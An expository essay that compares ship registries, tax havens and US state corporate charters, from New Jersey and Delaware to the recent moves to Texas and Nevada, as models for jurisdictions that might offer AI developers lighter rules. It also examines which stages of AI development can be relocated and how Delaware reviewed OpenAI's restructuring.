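# Flags of convenience, tax havens and data havens as models for AI havens

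## What a haven sells and what an AI developer needs

A haven is a jurisdiction that earns money by offering foreigners lighter rules than they face at home. The best-known havens offer low taxes and banking secrecy, but Delaware also charters companies that operate elsewhere, and Panama registers ships whose owners live abroad. An AI haven would draw AI developers or operators by offering lighter rules on AI. Writers have predicted since 2023 that such havens will appear, and Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* already describes Singapore and Estonia as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups. Could a small country attract AI developers the way Panama attracted shipowners?

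A shipowner who pays Panama to register a ship gets a different set of laws, but no dock, crew or fuel. Palan (2002) named this kind of business in the title of *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty*, although the host (the jurisdiction that offers the lighter rules) need not be a sovereign state. Bruner (2024) points out in *National Identity and Economic Development in Market-Dominant Small Jurisdictions* that the power to write its own laws is enough. For example, Bermuda is a British territory, but its reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, make up about 36 per cent of the global reinsurance market, measured by net premiums for property and casualty cover.

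### Legal hooks and regulatory arbitrage

A legal hook is the fact about a person or firm that makes a law apply to them. For a ship, the hook is its flag. Under the law of the sea, a ship has the nationality of the country whose flag it is entitled to fly. Countries usually grant that nationality by registration, and the legal scholar Barnes explains that each country sets the terms in its own domestic law. A tanker whose owner lives in Athens can therefore have Liberian nationality.

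A company's internal affairs are governed by the law of the place that chartered it. If shareholders sue the directors of a Delaware-chartered company whose offices are all in California, Delaware law applies. Income tax often depends on residence, so someone who lives in Lyon and keeps savings in Geneva owes French tax on the interest. A server's location can also give a country jurisdiction. A Dutch court, for example, can order an Amsterdam data centre to disconnect a website whose owner lives in Brazil. Some rules depend on where the customer is, so a factory in Vietnam has to meet European safety standards for the toys it sells in Germany.

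Some of these legal ties are much easier to change than others. A shipowner can change a ship's flag by filing some forms and paying a fee. Changing residence usually means leaving the country, and a seller cannot relocate its customers.

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the connection that determines which law applies to an activity, while leaving the activity itself mostly unchanged. In 2018, shortly before the EU's new privacy law took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. The users stayed where they were and the website looked the same, but less strict American privacy law now covered them. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes this case and that of the file-sharing program Kazaa. After litigation in the Netherlands, Kazaa's founders sold it to a company chartered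 in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law. The program kept running on its users' own computers all over the world.

Riles (2014), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, sets out three conditions for regulatory arbitrage. First, the product must be worth the same to the buyer under either law. An investor who wants a swap, a contract in which two parties exchange streams of payments, does not care whether the bank books it through its New York office or its Dubai office. Second, the difference between the two laws must be clear, and stable enough to rely on. Third, the gain must exceed the cost of obtaining it, which here might include finding an adviser with an office in Dubai. Riles distinguishes this jurisdictional arbitrage from categorical arbitrage, in which a firm changes its legal category, for example by offering a bank's services through an entity that does not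 count as a bank. Havens offer the jurisdictional kind, though clients often combine the two.

### The bargain from both sides

A haven's client, the person or firm that uses it, has reason to move if the rules it escapes cost more than the move, the lost customers and the added risk combined. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs a firm $10 million a year, and that a foreign charter, with its lawyers and duplicate offices, costs $4 million. Moving would save the firm $6 million, before counting lost customers or risk. But if the firm makes $200 million a year, and 5% of that comes from customers who will not deal with an offshore supplier, it would give up $14 million to save $10 million, still without counting risk.

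A firm that moves to escape one law also gives up the other laws of the place it leaves. Pollman cites the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's example of a company that would be better governed under a Delaware charter but chooses Bermuda to save tax. A move can also bring a firm under laws it doesn't want. Facebook had placed those 1.5 billion users with its Irish office to benefit from low corporate tax, and the choice later threatened to bring them under European privacy law. Pollman calls this bundling. A place's laws come as a package, along with its skilled workers, investors and reputation, and the harder it is to take one item without the others, the less a firm gains by moving.

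The risk of using a haven is harder to price. In 2017 the transport authority in London, Uber's most valuable European market, refused the firm a new licence, partly because companies in the group had used a software tool to evade regulators in other jurisdictions. Uber won the licence back on appeal the next year, with conditions. A firm may also benefit from a haven without moving there. An article in ProMarket describes companies playing jurisdictions off against each other to shape AI rules as well as evade them. A believable threat to leave may be enough to shape the rules.

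The host gains if its fees exceed the harm it suffers, including from any retaliation by other countries. Being small helps, because a country with few companies of its own gives up little revenue when it sets a low tax rate, and because fees that would be negligible in the French budget can matter a great deal to an island. *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens* (Dharmapala, 2023) notes that small jurisdictions may rely on incorporation fees to pay for public services.

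The harm may also occur far from the haven. Riles gives the example of AIG, an American insurer that nearly failed in 2008 after trading by a subsidiary in London. US regulators had little control over those trades, yet the rescue put $182 billion of American taxpayers' money at risk. London is a large financial centre, but a small host benefits in the same way when it books the business and another country pays for the failures.

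Retaliation can wipe out the gain. Nauru, a Pacific island that had run short of phosphate to sell, attracted hundreds of banks that existed only on paper, but lost most of this business after it refused to comply with international rules against money laundering. Moon, in *Tax Havens as Producers of Corporate Law*, takes this case from an earlier book by Bruner. *Outlaw Heaven*, a study of why states become tax havens, gives less weight to such pressure. It counts weak international punishment, along with foreign investment, among the benefits of being a haven. The drawbacks it lists are becoming a renegade and relying on a development strategy that can fail.

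Successful hosts appear to gain a lot. In *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?*, Dharmapala and Hines (2006) cite per-capita growth of 3.3 per cent a year in tax havens between 1982 and 1999, against 1.4 per cent for the world. Yet by Dharmapala's count, only 31 of the 75 countries and territories with fewer than a million people are tax havens, which raises the question of why the other 44 are not.

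Dharmapala and Hines prefer credibility as the explanation. A client who moves a hook relies on the host's law staying the same for years, and a promise from a government with weak courts is worth little. They estimate that the chance of a typical small country being a tax haven rises from 24 to 63 per cent as the quality of its government improves from Brazil's level to Portugal's. A comparison across countries cannot by itself rule out the possibility that haven money pays for better government. But the effect persisted when they used the origin of each country's legal system, which long predates its present tax policy, to isolate differences in governance that the haven business did not cause.

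A haven's dependence on its clients' fees can make its promises to them believable. Bruner compares this dependence to a bond, because the haven would hurt itself by breaking those promises. The haven must also keep foreign regulators satisfied that it supervises enough, and clients satisfied that it does not supervise too much.

Moon doubts that every host needs to be so careful. A country's rulers are not its whole population, and merely selling licences may suit them well enough even if the country never develops courts or a skilled profession. Moon suggests that Liberia and Panama may be hosts of this simpler kind. Good government therefore seems very helpful to a haven but not strictly necessary, and a client's need for it probably depends on how much the client has at stake.

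### Six conditions for a lasting haven

Whether the bargain holds for both sides over time comes down to six questions.

1. Can the client move the legal hook? A shipowner can change flags with paperwork, while a mining company cannot take the ore along.
2. Do other countries recognise what the host grants? A Panamanian registration is worth buying only if foreign ports accept the ship as Panamanian, and *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* argues that governments may refuse to recognise flags whose states knowingly let ships break international rules.
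3. Does the harm fall outside the host? If local people bear the damage, the host has reasons of its own to tighten the rules.
4. Does the host keep its promises? Once a client has moved, a change of law or a sudden rise in fees can trap it.
5. Can the client still reach its customers? Lighter rules are of little use to a firm that may no longer sell where its buyers live.
6. Do powerful states tolerate the arrangement? They can put pressure on the host or penalise its clients, and Eden and Kudrle argue that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has treated tax havens as "renegade states".

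The last question also covers the client's home government, meaning the government of the country where the firm's founders, staff, technology or assets come from or are located. That government may be able to stop the firm or its assets from leaving.

### The stages of AI development

A ship sails under one flag, but an AI company can spread its activities across several countries, and it may be able to move some and not others. When American rules slowed drone testing, for example, Amazon took its drone research to Canada and Britain. Yet it chose the areas around Washington and New York, two of the most expensive in the United States, for a second headquarters (it later dropped New York after public protest). Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, imagines an AI business divided in a similar way, with a holding company in Bermuda, a model licensed from Ireland and a rented data centre in Brazil.

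The most important distinction here is between a legal address and a physical site. The Cato Institute observes that havens in the international market compete mainly for the legal residence of businesses, whereas US states compete for employers' physical presence. Some stages of AI development depend on a legal address and others on a physical site. The stages to distinguish are research, training, storage of the finished model, inference and sale.

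In research, engineers design a model and try out ideas on smaller versions of it. They can reach computers over a network, so the work isn't tied to a place, but it depends on people with scarce skills, who have families and visas and prefer to live near other employers. Pollman's bundling therefore applies fairly strongly. A host could offer excellent law and still attract few researchers.

Training is the activity most firmly tied to a physical place. Software feeds a very large body of data through the model and adjusts it step by step, which for the most capable models occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips, and time on them, are usually called compute. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so it helps to pack them into one data centre or a few with very fast links between them, and a data centre needs a large, steady supply of electricity.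 A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, can choose the site before it starts, rent the machines, and train in a different country from the one where it is chartered. But wherever it trains, a building full of valuable hardware will be within reach of the local government. The chips may also have to cross a border to get there, and many of the most advanced fall under export controls, rules that require a government's permission to send goods, software or technology abroad.

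Training produces something far lighter, the model weights, which are the numbers the system has learned. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough compute can run the model. Even a very large model's weights fit on a few ordinary drives. A company can copy them to another continent in hours and keep the original, which a shipowner can't do with a ship. The weights are tied to a place only in that each copy sits on some server, which a court or a thief may be able to reach.

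Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Like training, it needs chips and power, and serving millions of users takes a lot of both. But because one user's request does not depend on another's, a company can spread the work over data centres in different countries and move it between them, though answers are slightly slower when the data centre is far from the user. Inference therefore ties a company to the right kind of hardware, and much less to any particular site.

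The remaining basis for jurisdiction is sale, which depends on the customer's location, and the developer cannot change that. The EU's AI Act applies in some cases to providers established outside the Union. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some readers see its provisions on foreign providers, including the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, as an attempt to stop developers from escaping by relocating. The business that sells to the final customer may not be the one that trained the model. A series on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) distinguishes developers, who build general-purpose models, from deployers, who adapt them for specific uses. Because deployers work in many places at once, the second post in the series sees a real chance for even small jurisdictions to enforce their own rules on the use of AI, whether or not they can regulate its development.

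## Company charters in New Jersey and Delaware, 1889 to 2026

A company can move its charter, the document by which a government creates it, more easily than most of its other legal ties to a place. American states were selling charters to outsiders decades before Panama opened its ship register to foreigners. Exxon held a New Jersey charter for almost the whole history of this trade. It received the charter in 1882 as Standard Oil (The Texas Tribune, 2026) and kept it until July 2026, although its headquarters had been in Texas since 1989.

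### New Jersey sells charters and loses the business

In the 1880s a company generally could not own shares in another company, and many states capped how much capital it could raise. Large firms that wanted to combine used trusts instead. The shareholders of competing firms handed their shares to one group of trustees, who ran all the firms together. States had begun to challenge these trusts in court when New Jersey offered a replacement. From 1889 its law let a company buy and hold the shares of other companies, so one New Jersey company could own competitors all over the country. A revision in 1896 removed further limits.

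Standard Oil made its New Jersey company the parent of the whole group in 1899. Fees and annual taxes from companies that did most of their business elsewhere eventually paid for much of New Jersey's government, and the journalist Lincoln Steffens called New Jersey a traitor state. Delaware copied the New Jersey law in 1899 and charged less, but it sold fewer charters than New Jersey for more than a decade.

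In 1913 Woodrow Wilson, New Jersey's governor and the US president-elect, pushed through seven laws against monopolies. They barred most new holding companies and exposed directors to criminal penalties. Delaware still offered roughly what New Jersey had withdrawn, so lawyers took new clients there. New Jersey repealed most of the 1913 laws within a few years, but the business did not come back. A firm choosing a charter in 1920 had to worry that New Jersey's next governor might change the law again, a worry it did not have about Delaware.

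### How a firm takes Delaware law without moving

Suppose two founders in Ohio want to incorporate under Delaware law. They file a short certificate with the state, pay a fee and hire a registered agent, someone with a Delaware address who accepts legal papers for the company. Delaware does not require the company to have an office, staff or sales there. The company then registers in Ohio as a "foreign" company (one from another state), which Ohio routinely allows. Ohio law still covers its factory and employees.

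A few years later, a shareholder in Illinois claims that the directors sold a division too cheaply to a friend. Ohio, Illinois and Delaware all have laws about directors' duties. An Ohio judge hearing the case would apply Delaware's under the internal affairs doctrine, the US rule that the law of the chartering state governs relations among a company's directors, officers and shareholders. Without this rule, the directors of a company with shareholders in fifty states might owe fifty different sets of duties.

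A shareholder lawsuit against the directors of a Delaware company would probably be heard in Delaware. State law lets shareholders sue there even if the directors live elsewhere, and many companies' bylaws send such disputes to the Delaware Court of Chancery. Its judges specialise in company law and sit without juries, and their many published decisions help lawyers predict how later cases will go. An established company can also change its state of incorporation. The board proposes the move, the shareholders usually vote on it, and the company files papers in both states.

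The arrangement works only if other states accept Delaware's rules. Some European countries have traditionally applied the law of the place where a company is actually run, so the Ohio founders would gain little there from a Delaware certificate. Even within the United States, California has tried to apply some of its shareholder protections to companies that do most of their business there, but Delaware's courts have rejected the attempt.

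### What Delaware earns

Delaware collects an annual franchise tax from each corporation that holds its charter, whether or not the corporation does anything in the state. The smallest corporations pay $175 and the ordinary maximum is $200,000, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *How to Calculate Franchise Taxes*. WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn't released tax revenue data* gives a higher rate of $250,000 for large corporate filers. Partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs), a simpler form that many small businesses use, pay a flat annual tax instead.

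Delaware's forecasting council, DEFAC (2026), reports $1,324.4 million from the corporate franchise tax in fiscal year 2025, and another $522.1 million from LLCs and limited partnerships. After refunds, the two brought in $1,826.3 million, or 27 per cent of the state's general fund of $6,694.3 million. Filing fees raise the share to about 30 per cent. Excluding those fees, the revenue comes to roughly $1,700 for each of Delaware's approximately one million residents. Spotlight Delaware (2026) calls this income a key reason the state can do without a general sales tax.

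The number of entities registered in Delaware is still growing. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts 2.29 million, more than two for every resident, including 334,461 formed in 2025, 15 per cent more than the year before. But 70 per cent of the new ones were LLCs, each of which brings in little money. DEFAC's *Background Detail for the Preparation of the June 2026 General Fund Revenue* (2026) forecasts almost no growth in corporate franchise tax, from $1,338 million in 2026 to $1,344 million in 2028. It forecasts that revenue from LLCs and partnerships will rise from $575 million to $712.6 million in 2027, after Delaware raised their annual tax from $300 to $400. The Caesar Rodney Institute, a Delaware advocacy group, argues that without this increase the state's charter income would be shrinking after inflation.

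### The race to the bottom and its critics

Managers usually propose which state charters their company, and that state's law determines how far shareholders can hold them to account. William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that Delaware won fees by giving managers what they wanted, and that other states had to loosen their own laws or lose companies. He called this a race for the bottom and wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies.

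Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that Cary had overlooked how investors would respond. If Delaware law let managers take a company's money for themselves, investors would pay less for its shares. Raising capital would then cost the company more, and it would fall behind its rivals. A low share price would also invite a takeover, and the buyer might dismiss the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose a law that investors like.

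Winter's argument works best for rules that affect the share price enough for managers to feel it. Lucian Bebchuk objected in *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992) that some rules are worth a great deal to managers but make only a small difference to the share price. Takeover rules are an especially difficult case for Winter, because his argument relies on the threat of a takeover to discipline managers, and a state can attract managers by making it harder to buy the company and replace them.

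Bruner's point that a haven's dependence on fees makes its promises believable goes back at least to Roberta Romano's *Law as a Product* (1985), which applied it to Delaware. Delaware's constitution also makes sudden reversals difficult, because changing the company law requires two-thirds of each house of the legislature. New Jersey had more people and more industry than Delaware, so it could more easily bear the loss of fees when it drove its clients away in 1913.

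In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar doubted that states competed much for company charters. Most states tax companies for doing business there, wherever they are chartered, so an extra charter brings in almost nothing. No other state had built a court to rival Delaware's Court of Chancery for large public companies, either. On this view, Delaware in 2002 was closer to a monopolist than to a competitor. Mark Roe added in *Delaware's Competition* (2003) that the state's most serious rival was the federal government, because Congress can replace state company law whenever it chooses. Congress had done so in part in 2002, when it set rules for the audit committees of listed companies.

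In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines tested whether Delaware law helps or harms investors by comparing the value of more than 4,000 listed American firms between 1981 and 1996. He measured value by Tobin's Q, a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. After adjusting for differences such as size, industry and profitability, he found that Delaware firms were worth about 5 per cent more than firms chartered elsewhere. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids. The comparison cannot fully rule out that promising firms choose Delaware for other reasons, such as their lawyers' familiarity with its law.

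Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) applied a similar method to later years and separated small firms from large ones. Small Delaware firms were worth more between 1991 and 1996, but not afterwards. The larger firms, 98 per cent of the sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. It is hard to see why better law would help only small firms and then stop helping them, so the premium probably had some other cause.

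Neither study found that Delaware firms were worth less, which counts against the idea that Delaware is much worse for investors than other states. But Cary claimed that competition had dragged down company law everywhere. Comparing states cannot test this, because firms outside Delaware would have suffered too.

### The Musk case and the moves to Texas and Nevada

In January 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled a pay package worth up to $55.8 billion that Tesla had granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, in 2018. Although Musk had only about 22 per cent of the votes, the court found that he had effectively controlled the deal and that the shareholders who approved it were not fully informed. Tesla moved its charter to Texas that June. Katten notes that shareholders approved the package again the same month, but the court declined to revise its ruling.

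Delaware's Supreme Court restored the CEO's pay package in December 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission Of CEO Compensation Package* (2025), the judges held that cancellation was the wrong remedy because it could not return both sides to where they had started. The shareholder who sued received $1 in damages. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*, by Bell, Kristy and Grasso, notes that the decision left open when someone with a minority of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder.

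By then, in March 2025, the legislature had passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which protects certain deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. Suppose a founder with 40 per cent of the votes sells another of her businesses to the company. Under earlier case law, courts would review the deal closely unless an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders both approved it. As Troutman Pepper Locke explain, either approval is now enough, except where the controlling shareholder is buying out everyone else. Under SB 21, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes does not control the company, so Musk's 22 per cent would no longer make him a controlling shareholder.

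ISS Governance, which advises investors on how to vote, described the reforms as an explicit attempt to prevent departures that threatened a major source of state revenue. The new law also applied to earlier deals, unless a lawsuit was already under way by 17 February 2025. Shareholders challenged it under the state constitution in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, including its application to earlier deals, according to Hicks Johnson's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Statutory Safe Harbors for Conflict‑of‑Interest and Controller Transactions*.

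This episode complicates Romano's argument. Dependence on fees made Delaware responsive to the people who decide where a company takes its charter, and the two-thirds rule was no great obstacle. Shareholders who had bought into Delaware companies under the old rules and had not yet sued lost some of their protection. A host's promise to its clients may therefore be much firmer than its promise to anyone else its law affects.

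Jetley and Mulford's *DExit Trends* has the best count of departures. Between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, 33 public companies worth at least $250 million moved their charters out of Delaware, and five moved in. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. The largest of these was the computer maker Dell, worth $258 billion. More companies have tried to leave. By June, Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) had counted 17 proposals to move to Texas, and investors had approved 11 of them.

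These are small numbers in a country with about 3,600 listed companies of that size. Delaware has lost little tax so far. Even if all 33 companies had paid the top rate, the loss would be just over $8 million a year, well under 1 per cent of the state's corporate franchise tax. Delaware's secretary of state told the forecasting council in May that SB 21 and the state's marketing had helped calm companies, according to DEFAC's *Minutes of the Delaware Economic & Financial Advisory Council* (2026).

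New listings may be a better guide to the future, but Delaware's share depends on which companies are counted. For 2025, Jetley and Mulford put it at 77 per cent, leaving out companies worth less than $250 million. Data from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, reported in *DExit* (2026), put it at just under 62 per cent, with nearly 17 per cent for Nevada. In the first half of 2026, Delaware's share of the larger listings recovered to 87 per cent, but its share by market value was only 7 per cent because SpaceX, valued at $1.77 trillion, had chosen Texas.

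Texas and Nevada mostly offer directors protection from lawsuits. Texas opened a specialised business court in 2024, and in 2025 it let public companies bar shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they hold a minimum stake of up to 3 per cent. At a company worth $500 billion, a 3 per cent stake would be $15 billion of shares. Nevada makes directors liable only for serious wrongdoing such as fraud or a knowing breach of the law.

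The law firm Foley & Lardner finds that most companies proposing to leave Delaware are technology firms that a founder leads or a large shareholder controls, which fits Cary's argument. At Dell, for example, Michael Dell holds 78 per cent of the votes. But in six of the twelve departures in early 2026, no single shareholder held as much as a third of the votes. At the trucking company ArcBest, 63 per cent voted to leave, although the largest shareholder, the fund manager BlackRock, held only 15 per cent. Shareholders can also refuse, as they did at the aircraft maker Archer Aviation, where only 31 per cent supported a move to Texas.

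Exxon's shareholders were more willing to move the company. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Investors Approve Texas Redomicile Plan* (2026) reports a vote of 71.3 per cent in favour, although proxy advisers and some investors had warned that the move would weaken shareholders' rights.

Share prices so far give little support to either side. The SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* looked at 47 announcements of moves and compared each company's share price that day with the price predicted from the wider market. Prices averaged 0.22 per cent below the prediction, a gap easily small enough to be chance. But with only 47 announcements, the study could have missed a real effect of half a per cent, which at Dell's size would be more than $1 billion.

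Kahan and Kamar could not find states competing for company charters in 2002. That competition now seems real, but their point that charters bring a state little money still has force. Texas taxes Exxon for its business in the state and would do so under a New Jersey charter too. Texas's leaders appear to want prestige, work for local lawyers and perhaps the headquarters that might follow. A state may therefore compete for companies even when charter fees would hardly repay the effort.

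### What a charter does not cover

New Jersey could decide what a company was allowed to own under state law, but it could not exempt the company from other governments' laws. Northern Securities, a New Jersey holding company, controlled competing railways in the north-west. Its charter allowed it to own their shares, but in 1904 the US Supreme Court ruled that this was no defence against federal antitrust law. In 1911 the court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, another New Jersey holding company.

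Exxon's recent move of its charter from New Jersey to Texas shows the same limit. No operations or employees moved with the charter, so the same environmental regulators oversee each refinery. New Jersey had sued Exxon in 2022 over the costs of climate change, and a court dismissed the case in 2025. The claim concerned damage in New Jersey, so the state could have made it against a company chartered in Texas.

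An AI developer would escape almost no rules on products, customers or hardware by moving its charter. If it moved from Delaware to Nevada, its shareholders might find it harder to sue the directors, but a family in Ohio that blamed the company's chatbot for an injury could still sue under Ohio law. The company would still need an export licence to send restricted chips abroad, and European rules would still apply to its European customers. A charter can affect how a developer behaves, since it helps determine who controls the board and whether directors may put safety ahead of profit. It could matter more for firms run largely by AI agents.

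A charter may even give the host state a hold over the firm. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, although it works mainly from San Francisco. It later put its commercial business into a company that the nonprofit controlled, and in 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended that control. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which under OpenAI's stated mission means all of humanity. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and OpenAI dropped the original plan the next year.

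The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what OpenAI had to accept before Jennings agreed not to object. The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new commercial company and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit keeps a safety committee that can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the commercial board but may attend all its meetings. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general before making significant governance changes.

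On paper, these powers over a leading AI developer are stronger than those most governments have. Their effect depends on whether the nonprofit's directors will use them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

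Delaware had this leverage partly because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. An ordinary Delaware company has no charitable mission for the attorney general to defend. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce that duty.

OpenAI could not have avoided all this just by moving its charter elsewhere. California's attorney general also oversees charities that operate in the state, and negotiated separate terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI signed it the day before Delaware announced its decision.

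## Ship registers open to foreigners, 1917 to 2026

Ships need a nationality because most of the sea belongs to no country. When a tanker leaves coastal waters, it is subject mainly to the law of its flag state, the country that registered it. A ship may have only one nationality at a time. If it has none, no government will protest on its behalf, and under the law of the sea any country's navy may stop and board it.

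The flag state sets the rules on who may work aboard and on what terms. It decides whether to tax the ship, provides the safety certificates that ports and insurers ask to see, and can prosecute a sailor who attacks another on the high seas. A port state, the country whose port the ship enters, also has powers over the ship, but mostly while the ship is in port.

A traditional register is for a country's own shipowners. Britain's register still requires at least some national ownership, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026). An open registry accepts ships from owners in any country, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience.

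### Panama's first customers

The Panama Ship Registry's *Our Organization* traces the register to a law of December 1917 and dates its opening to foreigners to 1925. In *Second Registers* (2009), the historian Rodney Carlisle dates it to 1919. Carlisle's date fits better, because two of the largest American liners took Panama's flag in 1922.

Those liners, the Resolute and the Reliance, moved to Panama's flag so that they could serve alcohol. The US attorney general had decided that Prohibition applied to American ships even on the high seas. Passengers then cancelled more than fifty bookings on the Resolute alone, many for the expensive cabins, according to a company statement in GG Archives' *United American Lines (Harriman Line)*. The ships could open their bars under Panama's flag once they left American waters.

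Other early users had similar reasons. Carlisle's *Danzig* lists rum-runners, banana carriers, a Norwegian whaling fleet and ships that took weapons to Spain during its civil war. Panama had not joined the European agreement against arming either side, so its ships could legally carry the weapons.

Tankers joined Panama's register in 1935, when Standard Oil of New Jersey, later Exxon, moved 25 of them there from Danzig's. Danzig was a self-governing Baltic city with a largely German population. Standard Oil's German affiliate had begun using the city's flag after the First World War to stop the Allies from taking the ships as reparations. The Nazis won Danzig's elections in 1933, but Carlisle could not establish whether politics or business prompted the move to Panama. Panama charged $151,095, just under 60 cents a ton. The German crews stayed aboard until 1939.

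War in Europe gave American owners another reason to change flags. The Neutrality Act of November 1939 barred American ships from the war zones, so United States Lines wanted to transfer eight ships to Panama to keep them sailing to Britain and France. Secretary of State Cordell Hull objected that such transfers would evade the spirit of the act (*Transfer of Ships*, Waikato Times, 1939). President Roosevelt blocked the plan, and *America's Ships*, in The Post, reports that Panama also refused the ships because accepting them would conflict with its own neutrality.

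The US government objected to only some transfers. In 1939 it let a Standard Oil tanker go to the company's Panamanian subsidiary, according to the ship's official record, the Maritime Administration's *Dean Emery*. The State Department's *Request by the United States for Panamanian cooperation* shows that a year later it asked Panama to help keep ships from passing to Japan. American officials treated Panama's register as something they could influence well before they had a formal doctrine about it.

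### Liberia's register and its American managers

After the war the US government sold hundreds of surplus cargo ships, and many were later registered in Panama. By September 1953 Panama had 606 ships and the fourth-largest ocean-going fleet in the world, according to a naval officer's article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

By then some owners had found an alternative to Panama. Officials there had begun to demand private payments, as Carlisle explained in *The "American Century" Implemented* (1980), and the country went through riots and coups between 1947 and 1949. Edward Stettinius, US secretary of state until 1945, offered shipowners Liberia, a West African republic that began as a settlement for freed American slaves. *Acts Passed by the Legislature, Republic of Liberia* (1948) records that the legislature approved an agreement with Stettinius's firm in December 1947 and chartered a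 development company, the Liberia Company. Liberia adopted a maritime code in 1948.

Americans wrote much of the new law. Standard Oil's lawyers helped to draft the maritime code, and the Republic of Liberia's *Liberian Maritime Law* (2022) still adopts the general maritime law of the United States. The company law was based on Delaware's. Roger Foster, general counsel of the Securities and Exchange Commission (1948), reviewed a draft and found that almost all its departures from Delaware's rules loosened them. For example, Delaware required two-thirds of the shares to approve a merger, while the Liberian draft required only a majority of the votes. Foster warned that shares in such companies could be "traps for the unwary" if sold to the American public.

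The State Department did not try to stop the project. It borrowed an official from the Securities and Exchange Commission to advise Liberia's president, William Tubman. Assistant Secretary of State Thorp then asked for more of the official's time to settle the remaining disagreements over the two codes (Thorp 1949).

A shipowner could use the register without visiting Liberia. Owners usually formed a Liberian company to own the ship, and a trust company set up by Stettinius's group acted as its local agent. The owner then showed proof of ownership and a certificate of the ship's condition, paid the fees and received the ship's papers. An American corporation managed the register from the start, according to MarineLink's *Fred T. Lininger Dies* (2007), an obituary of the man who ran it for decades. The first ship, a tanker belonging to the Greek owner Stavros Niarchos, joined in March 1949.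 Liberia overtook Panama in tonnage in 1955, according to the Liberian Registry's *Sharing Our Milestones*.

Liberia earned little from its ship register. World Defense Review (2011) put the treasury's income from it at about $13 million a year, or roughly $3 per Liberian, a tiny fraction of what Delaware earns per resident from corporate charters. Still, the government was poor and had few other sources of money that required so little effort.

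This arrangement helps to explain how a host with weak institutions could keep its clients. Shipowners relied on managers in the United States at least as much as on the government in Monrovia. Liberia fell into civil war at the end of 1989, yet according to the legal handbook *Ship Registration*, the register kept operating through that war, a second one and an epidemic.

The managers could also leave. In 1992 the company that ran Liberia's register, by then called International Registries, opened another in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific republic with about 60,000 citizens that left its defence to the United States. Four years later an American owner, Overseas Shipholding Group, moved 27 ships there from Liberia, citing the war. Liberia threatened to sue International Registries, let its contract lapse and hired another American firm, which took over in January 2000. According to Carlisle's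 figures, the Marshall Islands fleet tripled between 2002 and 2007, while Liberia's grew by less than 50%.

### What one ship saved

A Liberty ship, the standard American wartime freighter, cost 25 to 35 per cent more to run under the American flag than under Panama's, according to the officer writing for the Naval Institute, who drew on testimony that owners and unions gave to a Senate committee around 1950. The difference was more than $100,000 a year, so running the ship under Panama's flag probably cost about $300,000 to $400,000 a year.

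The table takes $100,000 as the saving and applies Panama's fees to a ship of 7,200 tons, about the size of a Liberty ship.

| Item | Effect of choosing Panama's flag over the American one |
|---|---|
| Crew wages | Saves $90,000 to $95,000 a year |
| Repairs and other running costs | Saves $5,000 to $10,000 a year |
| Registration fee, $1 a ton | Costs $7,200, once |
| Annual tax, 10 cents a ton | Costs $720 a year |
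| US tax on profits | Postponed until the owner brings the money home |

Nearly all the saving came from wages. Panama let owners hire crews from anywhere, while an American-flag ship had to employ mostly Americans at American rates. The unions, which preferred to talk about taxes and safety rules, conceded to the committee that wages might make up 90 per cent of the gap. Repairs mattered less, although American shipyards charged about twice as much as foreign ones and American-flag ships owed a 50 per cent duty on non-emergency work done abroad.

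The tax advantage is harder to put in dollars. Panama had no income tax, and the United States taxed a foreign subsidiary's profits only when they reached the American parent, so an owner could buy the next ship with untaxed profits. The article predicted that the US Treasury would lose little because the tax would eventually come due, but an owner who kept reinvesting abroad could defer it for decades.

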